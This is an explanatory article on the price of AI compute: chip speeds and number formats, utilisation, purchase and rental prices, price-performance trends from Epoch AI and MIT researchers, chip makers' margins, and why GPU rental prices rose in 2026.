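# Hardware overhang and the price of AI compute: how fast computing gets cheaper and how that shapes the deployment of AI

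## What AI compute is and how its price is counted

Compute is the computing work used to train or run an artificial intelligence system. People in the field also use the word for the chips that do this work. Compute is one of the largest costs of AI, and its price affects who can build a powerful system, how soon, and how many copies can run. The price also matters to an old argument in AI safety about "hardware overhang", the possibility that computing power accumulates unused until a new system or the end of a restriction suddenly puts it to use. Following that argument requires knowing a few units and distinguishing at least five meanings of "the price of compute".

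### Operations, chips and number formats

The basic unit of AI compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A language model consists mostly of a very long list of such numbers, called weights, and running the model means repeatedly multiplying and adding them. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed, just as kilowatt-hours measure energy and kilowatts measure power. Some writers instead measure work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or a little under 10^20 operations.

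Developers do nearly all of this arithmetic on accelerators, chips that perform many multiplications at once. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, first made for video games) and Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, remains a common yardstick even though faster chips have followed it. At launch, NVIDIA (2022) gave a preliminary top speed of about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 10^15 FLOP/s. The datasheet from NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion, but according to a footnote, that speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero in networks whose zeros fall in a regular pattern. Without it the speed halves to about 990 trillion, so 10^15 is a fair round number.

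The "16-bit" matters because a chip's speed depends on how many binary digits it uses for each number. Fewer digits make the arithmetic faster but the numbers coarser. According to the 2022 figures, an H100 performs roughly 60 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 1,000 trillion in 16-bit and 2,000 trillion in 8-bit. Most of the first jump comes from circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, rather than from the shorter format itself. Eight-bit numbers are very coarse. In one of the H100's two 8-bit formats, one bit holds the sign, four set the scale and three hold the digits, which allows only eight distinct values between one power of two and the next. Neural networks still work surprisingly well with such coarse numbers, and the H100 can switch between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a network to another to protect accuracy.

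Comparisons of peak throughput can mislead when chips are measured at different numerical precisions. NVIDIA advertised the H100 as having about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100, by comparing 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the H100's peak throughput is 3.2 times the A100's.

### Training, inference and utilisation

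Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights a little at each step, typically for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, whether for paying users or for the developer's own research. A developer pays for a training run once, while the cost of inference grows with every token (a unit of text, roughly a short word) that a language model reads or writes.

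The same accelerators can often both train and run AI models, so the two uses compete for chips. According to International Business Times UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Elon Musk publicly asked in December 2026 to rent chips to run his company's Grok model, so that the part of its Colossus 2 supercomputer not rented out could focus on training.

No real job reaches a chip's rated speed. The share it does reach is called utilisation, and a large part of the shortfall comes from waiting for data. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, but its datasheet gives a memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the chip has to do around 300 operations on every byte it fetches to stay busy. Inference can fall far short of that. Writing one token for one user takes about two operations per weight, and a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so the chip does roughly one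 operation per byte and is idle most of the time. Operators raise utilisation by serving many users in the same pass over the weights. Training already handles many tokens at once, so it is less limited by memory speed, but thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, and they lose time to the network and to hardware faults. For a large training run, 40% utilisation is a reasonable working assumption, though the figure varies and good engineering can raise it.

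### Five prices

The purchase price is what the owner of a data centre pays for the hardware. The owner may be a big cloud company, a smaller firm that specialises in renting out AI chips (a "neocloud"), or an AI developer with its own site. Vendors commonly sell H100s eight to a server. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new eight-chip H100 server, or $40,555 per chip, compared with $68,035 per chip for the newer B300. The per-chip figures include a share of the server's other parts, and sellers may accept less than they ask.

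Most long-run statistics on hardware costs start from the purchase price. The most common is price-performance, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on buying a GPU. This measure uses peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. At the server price above, an H100 delivers about 1.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic and about 24 billion in 16-bit, so a price-performance figure is hard to interpret without knowing which format it uses.

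The rental price is what an AI developer pays a data centre operator to use one accelerator for one hour. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, points out that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without either knowing. Some of the variation in price reflects differences in what the customer gets. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and a customer who wants a chip today with no commitment would normally expect to pay more. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily prices in December 2026, separates on-demand rentals from interruptible ones, where the operator can take the chip back.

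The rest of the spread comes from differences in measurement. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised rate, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53. The two samples differ, so the gap is not simply a discount off the list price. A third index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, blends market prices with contract surveys and gives the big clouds more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. Rental prices rose during 2026 even as newer chips offered more speed per dollar. This can happen because rental prices also depend on demand at the time.

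The developer and, indirectly, its investors pay for a training run. If the chips are rented, the cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the rental price. A developer that owns its chips has to spread the purchase price over their working life and add power and upkeep, so the result depends more on accounting choices. Some estimates cover only the final run, others add earlier experiments and failed attempts, and a few include salaries.

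The cost of a fixed capability is what it costs, at a given date, to reach a set standard, such as a particular score on an exam. Companies that follow the leaders, academic groups, and anyone else content to match what already exists pay this cost. It falls as hardware gets cheaper and as better methods reach the same result with fewer operations. The leading developers mostly spend their money on trying to build a model better than any before it. So a frontier run, one among the largest or most capable of its time, can cost more every year while matching last year's frontier model costs less.

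Finally, users pay the company that serves the model a price per token, which providers usually quote per million tokens. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* tracks a daily blended rate across providers of frontier models and of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A token price has to cover the chips, but it also reflects the provider's margin, its competition and how efficiently it runs the model. If a chip that rents for $2.74 an hour produces 1,000 tokens per second for all its users combined, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, at a chip cost of about 76 cents per million. If better software doubles the throughput, the cost per token halves while the rental price stays the same. S&P Global Energy quotes its prices for chip capacity per million output tokens as well as per hour, but both figures express the rent, and users may face quite different charges.

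### Growth rates and doubling times

Studies of these prices report change in several forms, and converting between them takes only a little algebra. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, after t years it has multiplied by (1+g)^t. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1+g)

A quantity that grows 30% a year (g = 0.3) doubles in 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. The annual growth rate for a doubling time of T years is g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so a quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year.

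When growth is fast, writers often measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year gains log10(1+g) orders of magnitude a year, and each order of magnitude takes about 3.3 doublings. At 30% a year, a tenfold increase takes nearly nine years. A quantity that quadruples every year doubles every six months and grows tenfold in about 20 months.

Quadrupling is growth of 300%, so g is 3, though it is often mistakenly set to 4. A rise in performance per dollar corresponds to a smaller percentage fall in price, and the two percentages are also often confused. If a dollar buys 30% more computing, the same amount of computing costs 23% less (1 − 1/1.3), and if a dollar buys 100% more, the same amount costs 50% less.

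### A worked example

An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, and at 40% utilisation it delivers 4 × 10^14. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $190 million at the $2.74 that EconoTimes reported for completed rentals.

The bill is proportional to the hourly price and inversely proportional to utilisation. The last column uses the advertised rate of $3.53.

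| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Bill at $2.00 | Bill at $2.74 | Bill at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93 million | $185 million | $254 million | $327 million |
| 40% | 69 million | $139 million | $190 million | $245 million |
| 50% | 56 million | $111 million | $152 million | $196 million |

With the same model and chip, the run costs almost three times as much in the most expensive case as in the least expensive. A drop in utilisation from 40% to 30% adds a third to the cost, nearly as much as the price rise from $2 to $2.74. To offset that price rise, a developer would have to raise utilisation from 40% to about 55%. The number format could matter even more. Doing the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve the chip-hours, though in practice some of the work needs higher precision.

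Runs of different lengths can have the same rental bill. Seventy million chip-hours could be 100,000 H100s for about a month or 10,000 for most of a year, and the rent is the same if the hourly price is. Buying 100,000 H100s in their servers would cost about $4 billion at Hashrate Index's asking price, more than twenty times the rent for the run at $2.74 an hour. The owner recovers that money by using the chips for one job after another. At $2.74 an hour, it takes about 20 months of continuous rental to earn back the $40,555 price per H100, before electricity and other costs.

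A hardware overhang depends on both the price and the quantity of compute. The price determines who can afford to use existing chips, and the number of those chips limits how much computing anyone can suddenly start using.

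## How fast a dollar buys more computing

Economists and engineers tracked the price of computing long before there was data on AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, compared several of these older estimates in 2022. In William Nordhaus's 2001 series, the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys doubles every 1.6 years. A 2019 series from the research group AI Impacts shows slower growth since 1940, with a tenfold gain every 7.7 years, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Both series mainly describe general-purpose processors, which handle most of the work in an ordinary computer.

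People often quote two "laws" in place of such estimates, though neither is about price. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang's law comes from a 2018 remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, or a doubling every 13 months.

In 2024 Nvidia claimed a thousandfold gain in chip performance over eight years. As Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues pointed out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), that figure compares different kinds of arithmetic. It sets the 2016 P100, at 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against the 2024 B200, at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. The shorter numbers account for a factor of about four and sparsity for another two, which leaves a gain of about 130. The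 newer chip also costs roughly 6.5 times as much, at Epoch's prices of $5,700 and $37,000. So a dollar bought about 20 times more of the same arithmetic after eight years, a gain of about 45% a year, whereas the thousandfold figure, which ignores price, implies 138% a year.

### The 2022 estimate

Epoch AI's 2022 study found that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. The study fitted an exponential trend to the 32-bit speed per dollar of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, drawn from two existing datasets. It excluded earlier GPUs because chip makers rarely published comparable speeds for them and they were not yet general-purpose computers.

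The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known machine learning models, and 2.95 years for the 57 "top" GPUs, meaning those with the best speed per dollar in a given month. Epoch did not put much trust in the faster figure. Its interval was wide (1.54 to 3.13 years), and laboratories with growing budgets may have moved from middling cards to better ones, which would look the same in the data as better technology. Epoch settled on about two and a half years as the underlying doubling time and judged anything below two or above three implausible.

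The study used 32-bit arithmetic because it had the most data for it. Only 91 of the GPUs had both a price and a 16-bit speed, and their doubling time of 2.3 years was statistically indistinguishable from the 32-bit one. But by 2021 AI developers were doing most of their training in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) put the gain from switching to tensor cores at about a factor of ten on top of the ordinary trend, and a 32-bit series mostly misses that gain.

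Epoch AI's next measure covered only leading data-centre hardware, and its result is the title of Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*. For this kind of comparison, Epoch AI divided the release price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight and adjusted that figure with a producer price index for the data industry.

### The spending-weighted index

All of these studies treat a chip as one data point, whether customers bought a thousand of them or a million. In 2026 Epoch AI published an index that weights chips by what buyers actually spent. For each quarter Q it adds up over 24 chips:

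performance per dollar (Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here unitsᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold in the quarter, and priceᵢ is one representative purchase price in constant 2025 dollars. TPPᵢ (total processing performance) is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100 peaks at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000, a dollar buys about 6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second.

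The index rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 at the start of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which doubles the index every 1.7 years. The index rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The table shows the index for selected quarters, calculated from Epoch's data on spending and chips.

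| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Between the first quarter and the last, the index rose about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year, which is less than the fitted 49%. The fitted line is steeper because the index is flat at first and then climbs. More importantly, the twelve quarters include only one change of chip generation. The interval of 36% to 66% describes how well a straight line fits those quarters, and I expect the next few years to be less certain than that range suggests.

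US export controls also affect the index. From early 2024, Nvidia sold China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with them. The H20 offers about a third as much computing per dollar as the H100, and by early 2025 it accounted for more than a tenth of all spending. Without it, the index for the last quarter of 2024 would be about 9% higher. The US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025, and the loss of those sales caused part of the index's jump that year.

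Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, now uses the new index for its headline figure, which is that computing per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated two weeks later, still gives a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. Both can be right, since a long trend of 32% can easily include three years at 49%, but they lead to very different forecasts. Over ten years, computing per dollar would grow 16-fold at 32% a year and 54-fold at 49%.

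### Why the estimates disagree

The main independent estimate comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted a separate trend to each feature, though they found launch prices for only about two-thirds of the chips. The table compares their results with Epoch's.

| Source | Chips | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
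|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Rahman | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak speed | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 32-bit speed | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Bit-operations per second | 49% | 1.7 years |
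| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Memory capacity | 9% | 8 years |

Number formats explain much of the spread. The MIT team's figures for the same chips differ by ten percentage points between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and counting sparsity would raise the 16-bit figure to 50%. Comparisons between two individual chips can be even more misleading. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as the P100, though it costs six times as much. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, the ratio is closer to nine, so Epoch AI probably used a different format for each chip.

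Epoch AI's 2026 index multiplies speed by bits, which should remove this problem, because a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision has the same TPP at both. The GB300, the later of the two main Blackwell products, is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues noticed that the closely related B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while most chips are only twice as fast. Epoch's figure for the GB300 matches the 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, the GB300 is about as fast as the older GB200, and Epoch counts the two Blackwell generations as equal in its sales data, at about 2.5 H100s each. By that measure, the GB300 offers less computing per dollar than the GB200 because it costs more.

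The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending at the end of 2025, so counting it at its 8-bit speed instead of its 4-bit speed lowers the fitted growth from 49% a year to about 40%, almost exactly the MIT team's figure for 16-bit arithmetic. The higher rate is fair for someone who can run a model in 4-bit numbers, but 40% is the better estimate for anyone who can't.

The choice of chips also affects the estimate, though less than the raw speeds suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 16-bit speed growing 62% a year, against 36% in Epoch's earlier work. They attribute the gap to Epoch giving equal weight to many seldom-used devices and fitting tensor cores and ordinary circuits separately. Del Sozzo's team pooled the two because they compete for the same space on the chip. But data-centre GPUs became more expensive, by about 15% a year across the range and 23% a year for the fastest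 models. When growth is measured per dollar, the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 11 for 16-bit speed, and from 23 to one for 32-bit speed.

Estimates of growth in performance per dollar are at the low end when they cover whole machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 each year. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar grew by about a third each year.

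### List prices, paid prices and margins

Computing per dollar is hard to calculate precisely because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for its best chips and large customers negotiate. For the H100, Epoch AI collected figures ranging from $20,000–23,000, which the consultancy SemiAnalysis reported in September 2024, to $40,000, the top of analysts' estimates that year. Huang gave the most direct evidence when he disclosed that Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each, though both totals appear to be rounded.

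In Epoch's index, the H100's price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, this raises the chip's performance per dollar by a quarter on the same hardware. A study based on launch prices would show no change for the H100 after 2022. Epoch uses a single price for every other chip, so the index doesn't include later discounts on those chips.

The price also depends on whether it includes the server. One cost breakdown put a complete H100 server about 38% above the price of its eight GPUs. A constant premium wouldn't affect the growth rate, but comparing a bare chip in one year with a chip in a server in another would distort it. Adjusting for inflation makes less difference. Epoch's growth rate is 45% before the adjustment and 49% after it, and the MIT team's figures are all unadjusted. There is no obviously right way to adjust. After some debate, Our World in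 Data chose US consumer prices, which reflect what else the money could have bought.

Chip designers' profit margins cause the largest distortion. In Epoch AI's index, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as an H100. Its rated speed is about 93% of an H100's, so its advantage comes from its lower price, which Epoch AI puts at $4,059. Google designs the chip and buys it from Broadcom, which arranges its manufacture, so that price covers production and Broadcom's margin. An H100's price includes the margin of Nvidia, which keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after production costs.

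The TPU's advantage disappears when both companies' chips are compared at cost, or both at a price that includes a margin. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a production cost that implies a margin of about 80% on the chip. At that cost, a B200 would deliver about ten times as much computing per dollar as an H100 does at its selling price, well ahead of the TPU. If Google instead added a 75% margin to what it pays, the TPU v6e would cost about $16,000 and offer 1.5 times an H100's computing per dollar, a little less than a GB200 does.

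Neither adjustment is exact. Epoch AI left research, software and networking out of the B200's production cost, and Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, on which it probably earns less. Still, Google does have the sixfold advantage, which is mostly unavailable to anyone else. Customers who rent from Google or Amazon pay a further margin that the index leaves out.

The problem will grow as Google sells more TPUs to other companies. Epoch AI plans to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay once those sales become significant. The switch could make TPUs look like worse value from one year to the next even as the chips improve. Until then, the index will rise if the big clouds replace Nvidia's chips with their own, even if no chip gets better.

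### Rated speed and useful speed

Every figure so far uses rated speed, which assumes a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. Rated speed also leaves out the time that real jobs lose waiting for data. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about 32% a year faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data. Bandwidth per dollar grew only 8% a year. Inference limited by memory may therefore have gained far less than 41% a year over the long run.

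More recent evidence points the opposite way. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to a summary in its *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated capacity therefore provided about 1.8 times as much capacity for agentic inference as a year earlier.

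I don't think these findings conflict, because they cover different periods and kinds of work. Memory lagged for most of two decades, and then designers began to build chips and racks around inference. Rated price-performance is probably too pessimistic a guide to the cost of running AI agents in 2026. Extending the 1.8 into the future would be a mistake, since one year's improvement in how chips connect and share memory is weak evidence of the next year's.

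### What produces the gains

Epoch AI names three main sources of recent progress: denser transistors, better chip architecture and lower precision. It estimated that speed grows about 20% a year for a fixed number format and circuit type when it introduced its hardware database, but a later analysis put the figure at 36% for 16-bit arithmetic. At either rate, chip prices rising 15% a year offset a large part of the gain. Data-centre chips became much better value mainly because designers also changed the kind of arithmetic the chips do.

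Tensor cores are the clearest case. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor cores, in 2017, performed 64 of each in the same time, by multiplying two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and adding a third. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together raised speed roughly tenfold. Nvidia made some of the room for them by cutting 64-bit hardware, which scientists use for simulations but AI developers do not need. Its B300 chip has almost none left to cut. Designers can still enlarge and refine tensor cores, but they can switch from general to specialised circuits only once.

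Lower precision speeds up computing because a circuit for short numbers takes less space and each number uses less memory. Between 2016 and 2024, Nvidia's shortest floating-point format went from 16 bits to 4. Each of these two halvings roughly doubled the speed, a gain of about 19% a year for models that could tolerate the shorter formats. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and going to 2 bits would leave four. Developers already need extra computation to fit a model into the short formats without losing too much accuracy.

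Adding silicon is easier to repeat. Chips have reached the largest size that the manufacturing equipment can print, so Nvidia built Blackwell from two pieces of silicon, called dies, joined in one package. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, so each die is only about a quarter faster than the H100's single die. The extra silicon adds little to the cost. Epoch estimates that the dies account for less than 15% of the B200's production cost, or under $1,000, while the chip sells for around $37,000. Nvidia can keep adding dies for some time, though packaging and power become harder as it does, and a chip with twice the silicon needs more memory to supply it with data.

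Memory gets cheaper more slowly than the other parts of an AI chip. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips next to the processor, costs Nvidia about $15 per gigabyte. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of it, 2.4 times as much as the H100, so memory capacity roughly kept pace with speed. That memory accounts for $2,900, nearly half of the B200's production cost. Across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of spending on components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. If memory per dollar keeps improving by only 8% or 9% a year, it will slow the growth of computing per dollar more as its share of spending rises.

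### How long the gains can last

In November 2026 Epoch AI judged that designers had taken most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with "little or no room to shrink further." Del Sozzo and colleagues also consider it implausible that number formats can keep shrinking, and they leave open how long bigger chips and specialised circuits can compensate. Neither gives a date at which price-performance will slow. Epoch adds that Blackwell has kept to the long-run trend.

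By a crude calculation, a one-off tenfold gain from 16-bit circuits and tensor cores, spread over the 18 years of the MIT data, comes to about 14% a year. Without it, the team's estimate of 41% a year falls to about 24%, and the doubling time rises from two years to a little over three. I would treat 24% as a low estimate for the coming years rather than a forecast, because it is based on designers finding nothing to replace tensor cores. The high estimate, 49% a year, depends on more jumps like the one from the H100 to Blackwell, including the help from 4-bit arithmetic.

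Prices could also fall for reasons unrelated to technology. If Nvidia's margin on a chip that costs $6,400 to make dropped from 80% to 50%, the price would fall from $32,000 to $12,800, and a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computing. At 49% a year, technical progress would take more than two years to produce the same gain, but margins could drop this far within months if demand collapsed or a strong competitor appeared. The lower margin would not increase the world's supply of chips. In late 2026, though, most large AI companies want more chips than they can get, so Nvidia has little reason to charge less.

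## Why chip rental prices rose in 2026

When there are enough chips for everyone, better chips make older ones cheaper to rent. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, the rent on an H100, whose speed never changes, should fall by almost 30% a year. In SemiAnalysis's surveys, the middle of the price range for one-year H100 contracts fell from about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. By March 2026 it had risen to $2.35, and rents for newer chips then rose much faster. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used data from the index publisher Ornn to measure how rents changed between January and late October. According to Asianet Newsable, it found increases of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory.

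### What an hour on a chip costs its owner

A firm that rents out chips has to recover four yearly costs from the hours it manages to sell:

hourly price = (depreciation + interest + power + operations) / hours rented + margin

Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the chip's working life. The margin is the market rental price minus the costs, and it can be negative in a glut.

An H100 bought for $26,000 and rented out every hour for six years, or 52,560 hours, costs its owner about $0.50 an hour for the chip alone. The rest of the server adds 38% to the purchase price, which raises the hourly cost to $0.68. Interest adds $0.20, assuming a 10% rate on half the total purchase price, which is roughly the average debt if the owner repays steadily. Power adds $0.12 if each chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The building, networking,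 staff and repairs might add another $0.30. The total is about $1.30 an hour, or a little over $1.60 if customers rent the chip only 80% of the time.

The figures for interest, power, operations and hours rented are round assumptions, and a small firm paying full asking price for its servers would need to charge closer to $1.80. Even so, the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 left owners with almost no margin. In late November 2026 an H100 rented for $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Owners' costs for H100s already running were about the same as before, so nearly all of the increase added to their margins.

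### How scarcity reaches old chips

An owner with idle chips will accept anything above the cost of power and upkeep, about 40 cents an hour in this example. An owner with a waiting list can charge whatever the next customer will pay, which depends on what else that customer could rent. A B200 does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so if anyone can rent a B200 for $4 an hour, an H100 is worth at most $1.60 an hour for a job that runs equally well on both. If a B200 rents for $9.52, as it did in late November, that ceiling rises to $3.81. The newer chip still offers more computing for its purchase price, but in a shortage its owner keeps most of that advantage instead of passing it on to renters.

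The supply of chips grew quickly throughout. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, up 110% on a year earlier. But demand grew faster. In its spring account of the shortage, SemiAnalysis attributed much of the new demand to image and video generation and, above all, to AI agents that write software. It also argued that if AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents can go much higher before customers stop renting. SemiAnalysis uses these tools heavily and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has a close view of the market but isn't neutral.

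Meanwhile, users were paying less for AI. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, took the gap between rising rents and falling token prices as a sign that the industry's losses are growing. Those prices alone can't show this, because the number of tokens a chip produces has also changed. SemiAnalysis estimated that Blackwell chips running frontier models produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips, the H100's generation, did a year earlier. In late November, a B300, a Blackwell chip, rented for 3.7 times as much as an H100. If it produced 30 times as many tokens, its rental cost per token would be 88% lower.

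Phillips's evidence on spending matters more for future rental prices. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, said the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If that continues, developers will eventually have less reason to outbid one another for chips.

### What the rental indices measure

Most rentals by value are contracts of several months or years, which buyers and sellers negotiate privately. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its one-year H100 price and reports the middle half of the range. Providers of on-demand rentals usually keep the hourly price unchanged for long periods while their spare capacity rises and falls, so a shortage first makes chips harder to get and only later raises the price.

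SemiAnalysis's composite H100 index did not reflect the shortage of early 2026. The index, which gives the big clouds extra weight, was $2.84 an hour in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Over the same months, prices for one-year contracts rose almost 40% and on-demand H100s sold out.

Two other publishers, Silicon Data and Ornn, supply many of the price figures in the news. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, Silicon Data combines prices from around 100 sources and does not broker deals, while Ornn also connects data centres with start-ups that want short-term contracts. The exchange operators CME and ICE plan to offer futures on the two firms' indices, but regulators have not yet approved the futures, and CME missed its planned start date of 5 October.

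The $2.74 price for completed rentals is a better guide than the advertised $3.53 to what neocloud customers paid for H100s in mid-October. According to EconoTimes, the index behind the $2.74 price gives larger deals more weight and corrects for outliers. The advertised price is closer to what a new customer who wanted a chip the same day would have had to pay. S&P Global Energy's daily prices should make such comparisons easier, but they began on 1 December, too late to record the rise.

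### The record for 2026

Most price readings from Ornn and Silicon Data are publicly available only second-hand. The Ornn prices in the table come from the venture investor Tunguz and from a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The Silicon Data prices come from a Russian report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), and a guide to Silicon Data's indices, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*. Prices are in dollars per chip-hour.

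| Date | Measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | One-year contracts | 1.50–2.05 | | | | SemiAnalysis |
| January | Silicon Data | just under 2 | | just under 5 | | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| February | One-year contracts | 1.80–2.35 | | | | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March | Ornn | | 2.03 | 2.31 | | Tunguz |
| March | One-year contracts | 2.00–2.70 | | | | SemiAnalysis |
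| April | One-year contracts | 2.10–2.70 | | | | SemiAnalysis |
| Late April | Ornn | | 3.15 | 4.95 | | Tunguz |
| Late May | Silicon Data, neoclouds | about 2.60 | | | | *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* |
| Early August | Ornn | 2.69 | | | | 정 |
| Early August | Silicon Data | near 3 | | 5.50–5.80 | | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| 7 September | Ornn | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 | | 정 |
| 16 October | Completed neocloud rentals | 2.74 | | | | EconoTimes |
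| 28 November | "Implied" rental price | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 | 10.85 | EconoTimes |

The rows can't be read as a single price series. Ornn's B200 price in early March was less than half of Silicon Data's in January, although the market was tightening between the two dates. EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its November figures. Within Ornn's series, though, the B200's rental price nearly tripled between early March and early September, and the H200's more than doubled.

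The H100's rental price rose less and fluctuated more. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a month. In the 30 days to 7 September, it ranged from about $2.50 to more than $3. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January.

Contract renewals are a cleaner test, since the customer and the chip stay the same. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. By November, Kress said, customers were renewing multiyear Hopper rentals at up to twice the original rate. She also said that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction. Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that rents are rising, but the indices also show an increase.

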